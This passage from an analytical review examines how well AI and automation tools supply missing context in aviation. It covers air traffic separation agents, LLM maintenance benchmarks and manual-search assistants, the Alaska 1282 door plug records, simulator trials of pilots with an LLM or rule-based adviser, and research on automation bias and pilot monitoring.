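More realistic simulators could restore some of the missing context. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains that BluebirdDT can vary climb rates, delay the pilot's response, make the wind differ from the forecast and simulate a pilot who misinterprets an instruction. Simulating radio failures and aircraft that enter the airspace without permission is still future work.

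### How far training closes the gap

*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can prepare an agent for new situations. Aziz and Wei trained agents for future air taxis on pairs of crossing routes, varying the crossing angle and the amount of traffic. They then tested the agents on three kinds of layout not used in training: a merge of three routes, a merge followed by a crossing, and randomly generated routes. The best agent averaged between zero and 0.003 near-collisions per run, depending on the layout, while an older design averaged between 0.005 and 0.012.

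This is a real achievement, since a system that had only memorised its training routes would have done much worse. But a near-collision here means coming within 500 feet, and on the random routes the total time that pairs of aircraft spent within 5 miles of each other averaged 26 minutes per run. A 5-mile standard may be too strict for slow air taxis, but an agent with that record would fail the Bluebird examination immediately. Aziz and Wei attribute part of the problem to allowing only changes of speed. They also assumed perfect position data and error-free communications. On the random routes, they removed aircraft that had lost separation if those aircraft could slow to a stop, which probably prevented some near-collisions.

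Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small LLM from 2019, to steer one aircraft past five others in two dimensions. Other software detected the conflicts and called the model only when it was needed. The model's success rate over 1,000 test runs rose from 65.9% to 94.8%. The starting figure was only slightly better than the 64.3% achieved by an untrained network that chose essentially at random.

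After training, that small network reached 96.1%, slightly better than GPT-2, with about 12,000 trainable parameters compared with more than seven million for GPT-2. The task involved only distances, angles and speeds, so GPT-2's knowledge of language gave it no advantage. An LLM would be more likely to help when a pilot reports ice on the wings or sounds confused, but none of these experiments included such situations.

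## Evidence from aircraft maintenance

Maintenance records contain much of the context that the traffic simulators left out, such as an aircraft's equipment and recent faults. Mechanics also usually have more time than pilots or controllers to check an answer. These conditions should suit LLMs well, but the document a mechanic needs may be one of several nearly identical versions, or it may not exist.

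### From a fault message to a signature

When the crew of a Boeing 737 reports that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, won't arm, the mechanic looks up the fault in the fault isolation manual, which lists possible causes and how to test for them. *CAMB* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of an entry for this fault. The autothrottle needs an outside air temperature before it will arm. Aircraft with one type of temperature probe supply it automatically, but on others somebody has to type it in, so the only problem may be that nobody did. According to the manual, the arm light on a Honeywell control panel also stays off when the mechanic sets the light switch to "test". A mechanic who doesn't know which panel is fitted might take a working light for a broken one.

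The mechanic then has to find a repair task that applies to this aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs during production, so a task often covers only certain serial numbers, and a later modification can move an aircraft from one group to another. Manuals change too, so last year's copy may give an outdated limit. Earlier repairs also matter. If someone enlarged a damaged hole and installed a bigger bolt, the standard bolt in the parts catalogue will be too small.

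If a shift ends with a pipe loosened behind a closed panel, the next mechanic depends on the handover note to know about it. When the job is finished, someone tests the system, records the work and signs to return the aircraft to service, often relying on records of work that other people did. An AI system that receives only the fault message has none of this information.

### Answering from memory

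CAMB is a set of tests from August 2025 that includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions, most of them about 12 aircraft types. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, answered 68.9% correctly overall, and Claude Opus 4 answered 63.8%. Scores varied by aircraft. The best result on mechanical questions about the Airbus A320 was 82.5%, but no model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet that probably appears much less often in training text.

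The models answered without access to the maintenance manuals. A sample prompt asks where "the DC power control component (1VE)" is installed and offers four places, without naming the aircraft. Zhang and colleagues don't state which revisions of the manuals the questions came from, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be right for another revision. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help much. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 62.2% with it and 63.8% without. Reasoning is of little use when the missing fact is where a manufacturer installed a component, which a mechanic would look up anyway.

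In another test, which is closer to a mechanic's work, the model decides whether a description from the manual matches a fault. Three quarters of the pairs don't match, so always answering "no" would score 75%. Eight of the 13 models scored lower, although DeepSeek-R1 reached 86.9%. The mismatched pairs use descriptions that software picked for their similarity to the correct ones, and many models accepted them. The lowest scorer, at 41.6%, must have accepted at least 44% of the mismatched pairs, even if it rejected every matching pair.

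Zhang and colleagues turned 50 real 737 and A320 troubleshooting cases into trees of possible causes. The model reads the history so far and proposes what to consider next. The best score was 58%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 36%. With only 50 cases, the margin of error on the best score is about 14 percentage points.

Some of the answers may also have been impossible to deduce. In one case, a crew reported on 5 April that the radar was showing false weather. Mechanics replaced the control panel and the transceiver, then found burn marks near the antenna and replaced the antenna and its drive unit. Another crew complained on 9 April, and on 14 April the radar failed. Mechanics moved the transceiver to another aircraft, and the fault moved with it. The analysis in the case file attributes the first complaint to the burnt parts and treats the failed transceiver as a separate fault, although the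 history looks like that of a single persistent defect. The tree nevertheless leads from the first complaint to the transceiver. Its entry for the step after 9 April includes the failure on 14 April, which no model could have deduced from the history.

The mechanics identified the transceiver by moving it and seeing what happened. A model taking CAMB can't do this because, as *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, the benchmark has no interactive environment. All these scores come from models that were more than a year old by December 2026.

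### Finding the right page

*Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which mechanics spent 20% to 40% of their time looking for information. One job on an A320 brake sensor connector required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. If software could shorten this search, mechanics might also consult the manual more often, since some now start work without reading it fully.

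Ha and colleagues built an assistant for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172. The software stores each page as an image so it can search drawings and tables as well as text. It finds the five pages that best match a question and sends them to GPT-4.1, which writes the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 test questions from the manual, and experts checked them. The software ranked the right page first 69% of the time and had it among the top five 93% of the time. For questions about diagrams, these figures fell to 47% and 84%. Each question took about 17 seconds to search and answer on a modest computer and cost roughly one US cent.

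The questions in this test came from the same file that the assistant searched, so it always had the correct revision. The results don't show whether it would detect an outdated manual or a page that applied to different serial numbers.

Its most instructive failure concerned removing a radio antenna. The procedure is on page 337, but the software retrieved page 338, which has only a drawing, and four other wrong pages. GPT-4.1 then worked out a procedure from the drawings. It left out the manual's first step, switching off the master switch. It also told the mechanic to disconnect the cable before removing the screws, but in the manual the mechanic removes the screws first, then pulls the antenna away to disconnect it. A mechanic would probably discover the second mistake when following the instructions. The missing step is more dangerous because the answer looks complete without it.

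Ha and colleagues report that the answers were on average 87% similar in meaning to the correct ones, but this doesn't mean that 87% were correct. One answer gave exactly the right torque range and still scored slightly below that average.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, Ha and Islam (2026) added tool lists for a Lycoming piston engine. The engine's manual doesn't specify ordinary hand tools, so mechanics look up the size of a bolt in the parts catalogue or guess from experience. The researchers manually built a table linking tasks to tools, and the software produced complete lists for six of eight questions. For removing a cylinder, the software listed every tool but gave only part of the procedure, because it failed to retrieve the page where the procedure continued. The table also doesn't show whether a bolt is in a corner that needs an extension.

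### Which record the software reads

A single repair usually produces several accounts, written at different times. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 5,792 repairs of cockpit displays at GE Aerospace. They trained small text classifiers, not LLMs, to identify which of two common assemblies the workshop had replaced, and took the correct answers from parts records. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which Darrell and colleagues also used for their reviews of radio calls.

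| Text the classifier read | When someone wrote it | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's report | Before the display reached the workshop | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | After diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Repair note | During or after the repair | 0.91 |

The largest improvement from changing the model was 0.09. A company that wants to order parts before a display arrives has only the customer's report. A developer who tested on repair notes would therefore expect 0.91 and get 0.33. An LLM with more background knowledge might guess better from "display blanks intermittently", but it would still be guessing, because nobody would have diagnosed the fault yet.

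Records of the same repair can also contradict each other. GE engineers reviewed 168 cases in which a classifier reading technicians' reports had apparently been wrong. They judged that the report and the parts record were inconsistent in 126 cases, and blamed the classifier in only 35. The engineers could see the classifier's answer, which may have influenced them. But if they were even roughly right, software could help find repairs whose records need a second look.

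When a description is ambiguous, software can also offer several answers. *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (2026) does this by applying conformal prediction to defect reports from an FAA database. With this method, developers use known cases to work out how many candidates the software must list to include the right one, say, 90% of the time. A mechanic who sees a long list then knows that the description could mean many things. The 90% rate holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a modification that changes how a part fails can invalidate it.

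### Predicting rare faults

Predictive maintenance software searches sensor data for signs that a part will soon fail, so the airline can replace it at a convenient time. Serious faults are rare, as wrong readbacks are, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fault is developing on one flight in 1,000. The software detects 90% of these faults and wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of healthy flights. In 100,000 flights, there are 100 with the fault, of which the software detects 90. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are real is

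90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

Overall accuracy would hide this problem. The software is right on about 99.0% of flights, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.9%.

To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. They could also set the software to raise an alarm only after two suspicious flights in a row. If the fault lasts through both flights and the software's errors are independent, the software would catch 81% of faults and about 89% of its alarms would be real. But the errors probably aren't independent, since a sensor that reads slightly high today will often read high tomorrow.

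The 90% detection rate is also hard to verify because faults are so rare. Collecting 20 faults would take about 20,000 flights, and a detector that caught 18 of them could have a true detection rate from about 68% to 99%. Good maintenance makes examples even rarer, because mechanics replace many parts before they fail. When they replace a part after an alarm, it may remain unclear whether the part would have failed.

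An 8% hit rate can be worthwhile if each alarm leads to a five-minute check, but it is much less attractive if mechanics have to take something apart, because someone could make a mistake when closing an installation that had no fault.

### A removal that nobody recorded

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. No AI was involved, and the mistake happened in Boeing's factory, not in airline maintenance. But the NTSB's investigation report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), shows what information a system that reads only records would lack.

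In September 2023, workers needed to replace five damaged rivets beside the door plug. To reach them, somebody had to open the plug and take out the four bolts that stop it from sliding upwards. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and called for an inspection, but nobody created one. On the evening of 19 September, when none of the door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. The next day an inspector signed off the rivet work after checking that every recorded step had a signature. She didn't look at the aircraft, and no recorded step mentioned the plug. During later flights the plug crept upwards until it came loose.

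An AI system with the same paperwork would have had good reason to reach the inspector's conclusion, and a more capable model would have had the same information. Access to other records might have helped. A separate message tracker included an entry on 17 September that any removal needed a record first, and another the next morning that a mechanic was opening the "door". A system that read both sources could have pointed out that the removal record was missing, if it knew that this aircraft had a plug rather than an ordinary door, which opens with a handle. Even then, it could only have asked about the bolts, because the paperwork didn't show whether anyone had put them back.

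Records can be false as well as missing. Earlier that month, a contractor had recorded the rivets as replaced because they had confused the aircraft with another. Boeing's inspectors found that somebody had only painted over the rivets.

### Checking the aircraft itself

Automated visual inspection could supply some facts that nobody wrote down. Developers train software to find dents, cracks or missing fasteners in photographs. A Boeing employee texted a colleague a photograph of the closed plug that showed three of the four bolt positions, all empty. Suitable software might have detected this, but it would have needed information that the work was supposed to be finished, because empty bolt holes are normal while a plug is open. Insulation and a wall panel then hid the area, so a later photograph of the cabin would have shown nothing wrong.

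Inspection software needs the aircraft's history too, because a dent may be new, or mechanics may have measured it years ago and found it acceptable. False alarms are also a problem when there are many parts to inspect. If software wrongly flags one fastener in 1,000 as missing, it will raise about five false alarms on a section with all 5,000 fasteners in place.

Boeing has proposed a design that makes the mistake harder to overlook. It attaches the bolts to cords so that they hang in view when removed, and adds devices that must be engaged before workers can fit the wall panel. Boeing and its supplier were still working towards approval in May 2025.

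Where good records exist, software can search far more of them than a mechanic has time to read. This could be especially useful for repeat defects, which different people often record in different words. Before the AirAsia accident in 2014, the same rudder warning had recurred repeatedly, and software that brought those entries together could have given the technician a reason not to rely on another reset. *LogSyn* (2025) shows how an LLM can sort free-text logs from many aircraft into categories. The LLM put 3,454 entries from light aircraft under leaking engine seals and gaskets and 553 under mechanical engine faults. Somebody still has to check whether two similar entries describe the same defect, as the radar case shows.

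A mechanic can do that checking before the aircraft flies. Opening the manual at the antenna procedure would reveal the missing switch step in a minute, although automation bias could lead the mechanic to skip the check. The risk is greater if an airline lets software replace a required inspection, and the software may then need formal qualification. A sensible precaution for a search assistant is to display the original page, its revision and the serial numbers it covers beside every answer, and to give no procedure when the page is missing.

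## Simulator trials of pilots with an AI adviser

A mechanic can usually check an AI system's answer against the manual before the aircraft flies, but a pilot accelerating down a runway can't. Trials with pilots therefore need to measure whether the pilot asks, whether the answer is right and comes in time, and what the pilot does with it. In a 2025 trial, most pilots who could consult an LLM crashed in the simulator. Two crashed after it gave them false advice, but far more crashed because nobody told them a fact they hadn't thought to ask about.

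### Two take-offs at Telluride

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs recreated the conditions of two real accidents. Their 23 volunteers flew a fully loaded Beech G36, a light aircraft, from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. At 39°C the air was so thin that the aircraft performed as if it were at about 14,000 feet. Pilots normally take off into the wind, which here meant using runway 09. But that runway slopes uphill towards a dead-end canyon, so taking off in the opposite direction was safer.

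The researchers randomly assigned each pilot one of two assistants and did not tell the pilots which one they had developed. Their own assistant, LISA, used rules and machine learning to compare the state of the aircraft with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It read the airspeed, engine speed and other instruments, and gave short spoken and written warnings without being prompted. The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, an LLM from 2024, which could search the aircraft's manual, information about runways, and transcripts or other material from flying videos. It had a description of the aircraft and route but no live instrument readings, and it responded only when the pilot typed or spoke to it.

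In the weak-engine scenario, the engine reached only 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the usual 2,650 to 2,700. The pilot could detect this only from the engine speed gauge, and the right response was to reject the take-off. The staff then explained the fault and reset the simulator for the flap scenario, in which the engine worked properly. Flaps are panels on the wings that add lift but also drag. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but in these conditions the G36 needed them fully up. The pilot also had to choose the runway, maintain enough airspeed during a very gradual climb, and reach 14,500 feet to clear the mountains. Each pilot had two attempts.

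| Scenario | What counted as success | With Claude 3 Opus | With LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak engine | Rejecting the take-off | 0% | 80% |
| Flaps | Reaching 14,500 feet | 36% | 100% |

All the pilots had unlimited time to plan and could use the 419-page handbook and a web browser. The correct flap setting was available to all of them, but a pilot had to suspect that the usual setting was wrong before searching the handbook for it.

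### A false answer and a missing warning

Of the eleven pilots who had Claude, nine did not use it in the flap scenario. Claude gave the other two wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. According to Scientia's *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025), it suggested extending the flaps partway. Claude had again applied a usually correct rule instead of a more specific one, even though it could search the aircraft's manual. In August 2026, Yuan and colleagues found that newer models made similar mistakes, although those models acted alone and had no handbook.

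The false answer was particularly harmful because the pilots who received it had thought to ask. A pilot who is unsure about the flaps may still look them up, but is less likely to after a confident answer that agrees with their training.

The number of crashes alone doesn't prove that the advice caused them. Seven of the 11 pilots crashed in this scenario, including five who had not consulted Claude. If consulting it made no difference, the chance that both of the pilots who did so would be among the seven is

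7/11 × 6/10 ≈ 0.38

The better evidence is that the advice was wrong in a way that reduced the aircraft's performance, when it had almost none to spare.

Across both scenarios, the Claude group failed 18 times out of 22, and Arnold and colleagues attribute only two of those failures to a false answer. In the weak-engine scenario, Claude could not detect the low engine speed, and pilots who hadn't noticed it had no reason to ask. A more accurate model would probably have given the right flap setting, but it wouldn't have helped the pilots who never consulted it. Better answers might have encouraged more of them to consult it, since many had given up on Claude after finding it frustrating and long-winded.

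### What the comparison can show

The sample was small, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Arnold and colleagues don't state how many pilots flew with LISA. It may have been ten, because 80% isn't an exact share of the 12 volunteers outside the Claude group, and the results leave out anyone who declined to fly. With ten, eight pilots out of 21 passed the weak-engine scenario, all of them in the LISA group. There are 203,490 ways to distribute eight successes among 21 pilots, and only 45 of them put every success in that group, so the probability of this happening by chance is

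45 / 203,490 ≈ 0.0002

The same calculation gives about 0.003 for the flap scenario. The size of LISA's benefit is much less certain, because eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

The trial also doesn't show why LISA did better. Claude could search the same documents that the researchers had put into LISA, so access to documents doesn't explain the difference. But LISA had live data, spoke first, kept its messages short and reasoned by comparing the flight with past accidents, and the trial changed all of these at once. In the flap scenario, LISA warned about the runway and reminded pilots about the flaps, but it also gave them a climb speed and alerted them to airspeed problems. Pilots who are close to the ground and can't climb tend to pull the nose up, which slows the aircraft further until the wings stop producing enough lift. A simple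 airspeed alert might have prevented some of these crashes without using any information about Telluride.

Two more groups would help separate these explanations, one with an LLM that reads live data and offers advice unprompted, and one with a version of LISA that responds only to questions. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a naive LLM adviser can increase the number of fatal accidents. The flap advice makes this plausible, but the trial had no group of unaided pilots, so it can't show whether having Claude was worse overall than having no assistant.

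The scenarios also suited LISA, because it relies on accident reports and the researchers tested it on recreated accidents. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in situations unlike any earlier accident. The trial did not include ordinary flights on which a warning would have been a nuisance. An assistant that always advised rejecting the take-off would have been right every time in the weak-engine scenario. The flap scenario partly addresses this problem, because every pilot using LISA in it took off and completed the climb.

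The people who ran the trial had an interest in the result. Robertson is president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, and Scientia reports that the team is turning LISA into a line of products called "First Officer". The developers chose the scenarios and the competing system, but they describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of the work.

The volunteers flew Microsoft Flight Simulator 2020, a consumer product, at a desk with no motion and little peripheral view. In a real G36, a pilot might have felt the weak acceleration, so the 0% success rate may be too low. But the volunteers had been warned that the scenarios came from real accidents, which presumably made them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary flight.

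### An LLM that starts with the aircraft's warnings

LeRAAT, the GPT-4o adviser described earlier, also offers advice without being asked whenever a master warning or master caution (the general alarms of its simulated Airbus A320) comes on.

In one scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail as the aircraft approaches Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT advises the crew to continue and land, despite weaker brakes and flight controls, because more systems may fail if the aircraft stays in the air. A list of the current faults would not show that risk.

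LeRAAT still depends on conventional automation to detect problems. At Telluride, the low engine speed appeared only on a gauge, so an adviser that waited for an alarm would probably have given no warning. Developers could instead have the model review all the instruments every few seconds, but that would create many more chances for false alarms.

Schlichting and colleagues had three professional pilots fly the hydraulic failure and the fuel imbalance mentioned earlier. All three valued the advice on where to divert, and all wanted to talk to the system instead of typing. Those who followed its instructions resolved the situation faster than those who didn't. But with only three pilots, at least one of these groups had no more than one pilot, and deciding faster doesn't necessarily mean deciding better.

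The same laboratory has since taken part in a larger trial, this time in a real aircraft. Beach (2026) reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew two scenarios in a Learjet 25, one with an AI assistant and one without. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches documents for guidance. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed obscure failures, and in January 2026 they were still analysing the results. They had also built a newer version that can talk and interpret images. Test pilots are used to judging unfamiliar equipment, so a good result with them might not apply to private pilots, the group that Schlichting and colleagues expect to benefit most.

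### Hints, recommendations and pilots' opinions

Developers also have to decide how much of the decision an adviser should make. One study asked 32 professional pilots to choose diversion airports with two kinds of AI support. One kind recommended a solution, while the other gave hints continuously as the pilot gathered information. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that pilots accepted the hints better than the recommendations, relied on them less uncritically, and took about as long to decide. Uncritical reliance is a common problem with conventional automation. *Beyond Recommendations*, which describes the same study, adds that pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support, and that the hints helped them think beyond the limits of the system.

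This could matter a great deal when an adviser lacks a relevant fact. A pilot who has been comparing airports all along is more likely to remember that one has a closed runway than a pilot who receives a finished recommendation. Neither account describes the AI as an LLM, but the choice between hints and recommendations applies to LLM advisers too.

In a trial by the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025), seven two-pilot airline crews used an app called the Virtual Co-Pilot to choose an alternative airport after a technical problem. All 14 pilots considered it very useful, and 11 said it helped them decide faster. The app uses factors that pilots had identified as relevant in an earlier study, such as distance and runway length. That probably helps explain the crews' trust in it, but it also means people had selected much of the context in advance. DLR doesn't describe the app as an LLM.

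These opinions about the app don't show whether the crews chose better airports. Such opinions may also be unreliable. In the Telluride survey, some pilots gave Claude a 3 or 4 out of 5 for helpfulness because they had barely used it and didn't want to offend the researchers.

In a later European trial, described in CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, 21 commercial pilots flew three situations in a simulator in September and October 2025. They flew each situation once with an assistant called AIR-DA and once without it. The assistant followed radio instructions during taxiing and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and helped prepare for landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and recorded their decisions, but had not yet reported the effects. This design lets them compare each pilot's flights with and without the assistant. But a pilot may remember the important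 fact the second time, so the order of the flights could affect the result as much as the assistant does.

DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights that four test pilots made in a light aircraft in May 2025. They flew with DARWIN, a digital co-pilot meant for flights with fewer crew, and faced simulated emergencies. Four flights can reveal practical problems with such a system, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

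### Trials with controllers

Experienced controllers have been more sceptical. In interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, experts hesitated to accept AI solutions to traffic conflicts because they feared losing time and control. They also said the algorithms didn't fully capture some of their strategies, such as sharing the delay or extra distance among several flights. Students were more open to the tools. The experts' reluctance could be ordinary resistance to change, but their complaint about the algorithms was specific, and students may not yet know which considerations are missing.

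A trial by ENAC, France's civil aviation university, could distinguish the value of AI from the value of having any assistant. Controllers separated traffic with basic tools, with an assistant based on expert judgement, and with an AI version meant to reflect controllers' own preferences. If they did equally well with both assistants, the AI would have added little. ENAC promised results by the end of 2025.

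LLM tools for this work are at an earlier stage. *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)* (Berro, Stefani and Christensen, 2026) presents a prototype in which the controller decides how to solve a conflict and explains the solution in ordinary language, and an LLM translates it into an instruction for a conflict-resolution tool.

ChatATC, a model for the FAA's traffic managers, is closer to an adviser. Its developers trained it on 86,842 past plans for delaying departures to busy airports, and it answers questions about those plans. One of the developers, Max Li, told the journalist Keith Button that it sometimes gives wrong answers and that nobody should rely on it for decisions. Li said research with traffic managers could begin in 2026. He would eventually like ChatATC to offer three or four ideas at a time, even if half of them are useless, because a manager has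 time to reject the bad ones.

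## Experiments on monitoring automation and being surprised by it

A traffic manager has to notice that an idea from ChatATC is useless before rejecting it. Most plans for AI in aviation depend on this kind of checking, in the hope that a person will supply the context the machine lacks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the controller's job, which includes comparing each recommendation with what pilots typically do and with the local airspace, considering how reliable the system has been lately, and then accepting, modifying or overriding the recommendation. People can do all this, but in experiments going back to the 1990s they often failed to check a fact that was in front of them, apparently because the automation was nearly always right.

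### From a forgotten mode to a late response

Many automation surprises (unexpected or unexplained actions by automation) begin with a mode, a setting that determines what the autopilot does with the pilot's inputs. On some airliners, for example, the same knob sets either the angle of descent or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. A pilot who wants to descend at 3.3 degrees, at 145 knots over the ground, expects to lose

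14,700 feet travelled per minute × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet of height per minute

If the pilot has forgotten that the autopilot is in the other mode, the digits 33 can mean 3,300 feet per minute, almost four times the intended descent rate. The aircraft drops faster than expected, and the pilot looks for the cause, which could be a mistyped number, a change in the wind or a fault in the autopilot. If the search takes 20 seconds, the aircraft descends 1,100 feet in that time. If the pilot then decides the number was wrong and enters a new one, the autopilot is still in the wrong mode.

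Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that newer automation makes modes harder to follow. In older systems, a mode changed when a pilot changed it. Later systems also change modes automatically, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected height or approaches a speed limit, so pilots have to track changes that nobody in the cockpit made.

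In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how well pilots monitor automation. They tracked the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the mode displays. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes. Some looked at a mode display without working out what it implied for the aircraft. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, later warned that looking at an indication doesn't ensure understanding it, and that people can be aware of information they never looked at directly. The 2007 study provides stronger evidence than eye-tracking alone because it also recorded what the pilots did and tested their understanding of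 the automation.

The best figures for routine flights come from *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts's 2017 survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. It found that the average pilot had about three surprises a year, and that fewer than 10% of the reported cases led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or height. At those rates, an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, fewer than 300 of which would lead to an undesired state. Most surprises are evidently harmless, but pilots can only report the ones they noticed, and the simulator study suggests that they miss many mode changes.

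Researchers disagree about whether to blame the pilot for automation surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used field data to compare two explanations. One measures an individual pilot's thinking against how a pilot ought to think. The other holds that people and equipment produce understanding together, so surprise occurs when a reasonable interpretation of the available cues fails. The data fitted the second explanation well, which favours clearer displays over telling pilots to pay more attention. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* helps explain why the search for a cause can take so long. Pilots interpret events through "frames", which are previously learned knowledge structures, and a pilot with the wrong frame has to replace it, possibly while startled.

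### Automation bias and the false engine fire

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice without checking other evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the automation fails to report.

For *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied 25 airline pilots in a simulator. At several points the automation failed to carry out an instruction correctly, for example by not loading a new altitude, and gave no warning. The pilots missed a little over half of these failures, although their instruments showed them. Later an engine fire message appeared while the other engine indications remained normal. The pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish that there was a fire, but they shut the engine down anyway. Many later remembered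 other signs of fire that had never appeared.

Acting on a fire warning is reasonable, since warnings in real flights are usually true and an engine fire is dangerous. The mistake was shutting down a healthy engine without taking a few seconds to check the other indications. The false memories are more worrying, because a pilot who remembers checking will see no reason to check more carefully next time.

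That experiment had no group without automation, but a simpler one did. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. When the automated aid failed to report an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the accurate gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time. A follow-up experiment found that two people working together were as likely as one to miss events (errors of omission) or follow wrong advice (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced only errors of commission, perhaps because advice gives people something to question.

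The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review covering aviation, medicine and the military, in which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute such behaviour to limited attention, since people with several things to watch give less attention to the one that rarely goes wrong.

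Results from online participants probably overstate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Another three gave experts a realistic version of their own work, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts realistic work. Still, Mosier's airline pilots were experts doing something close to their job. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but it made no clear difference when the researchers told pilots they were accountable.

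### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, gave the classic reason to doubt that people make good supervisors of automation. According to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch a system that rarely fails, although people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on something that hardly changes. The operator's skills also fade without practice, yet taking over requires more skill than before, because something unusual has probably gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

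For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

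Bainbridge seems to have been wrong about hand-flying, at least for these pilots, but right about thinking skills, which matter more for contextual reasoning. The study didn't follow the same pilots over time, so it can't show that those skills had declined. But an AI adviser would take over more of this kind of thinking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions research on office work in which people who got fluent help from an LLM felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. If the same happens in cockpits, pilots might not notice their thinking skills declining.

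### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. According to Fortune's *Airlines pushing one pilot in cockpit passenger jets instead of two* (2022), the international council of planemakers was urging ICAO to draw up a plan for flights with one pilot at the controls during non-critical periods. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two. The study usefully tests how far equipment can replace the second pilot.

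In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, one with a passenger who became steadily more ill and one with two hydraulic failures. The captain left the cockpit, and the first officer had to decide when to call for help. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports that in eight of the 18 runs the first officer began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty. In four of those eight runs, the crew later worked together to correct the first choice of airport. Another first officer mistakenly kept flying towards Iceland to wait for the captain, although the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible and the airports in Britain were getting further away.

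The lone pilots also made errors that a colleague might have caught. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because doing so set off another alarm. Even two pilots could miss something. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, which was still available. The result, more than 3,400 metres, ruled out every nearby airport, so they flew about an hour further to London. The researchers couldn't establish whether the crews had left out reverse thrust on purpose.

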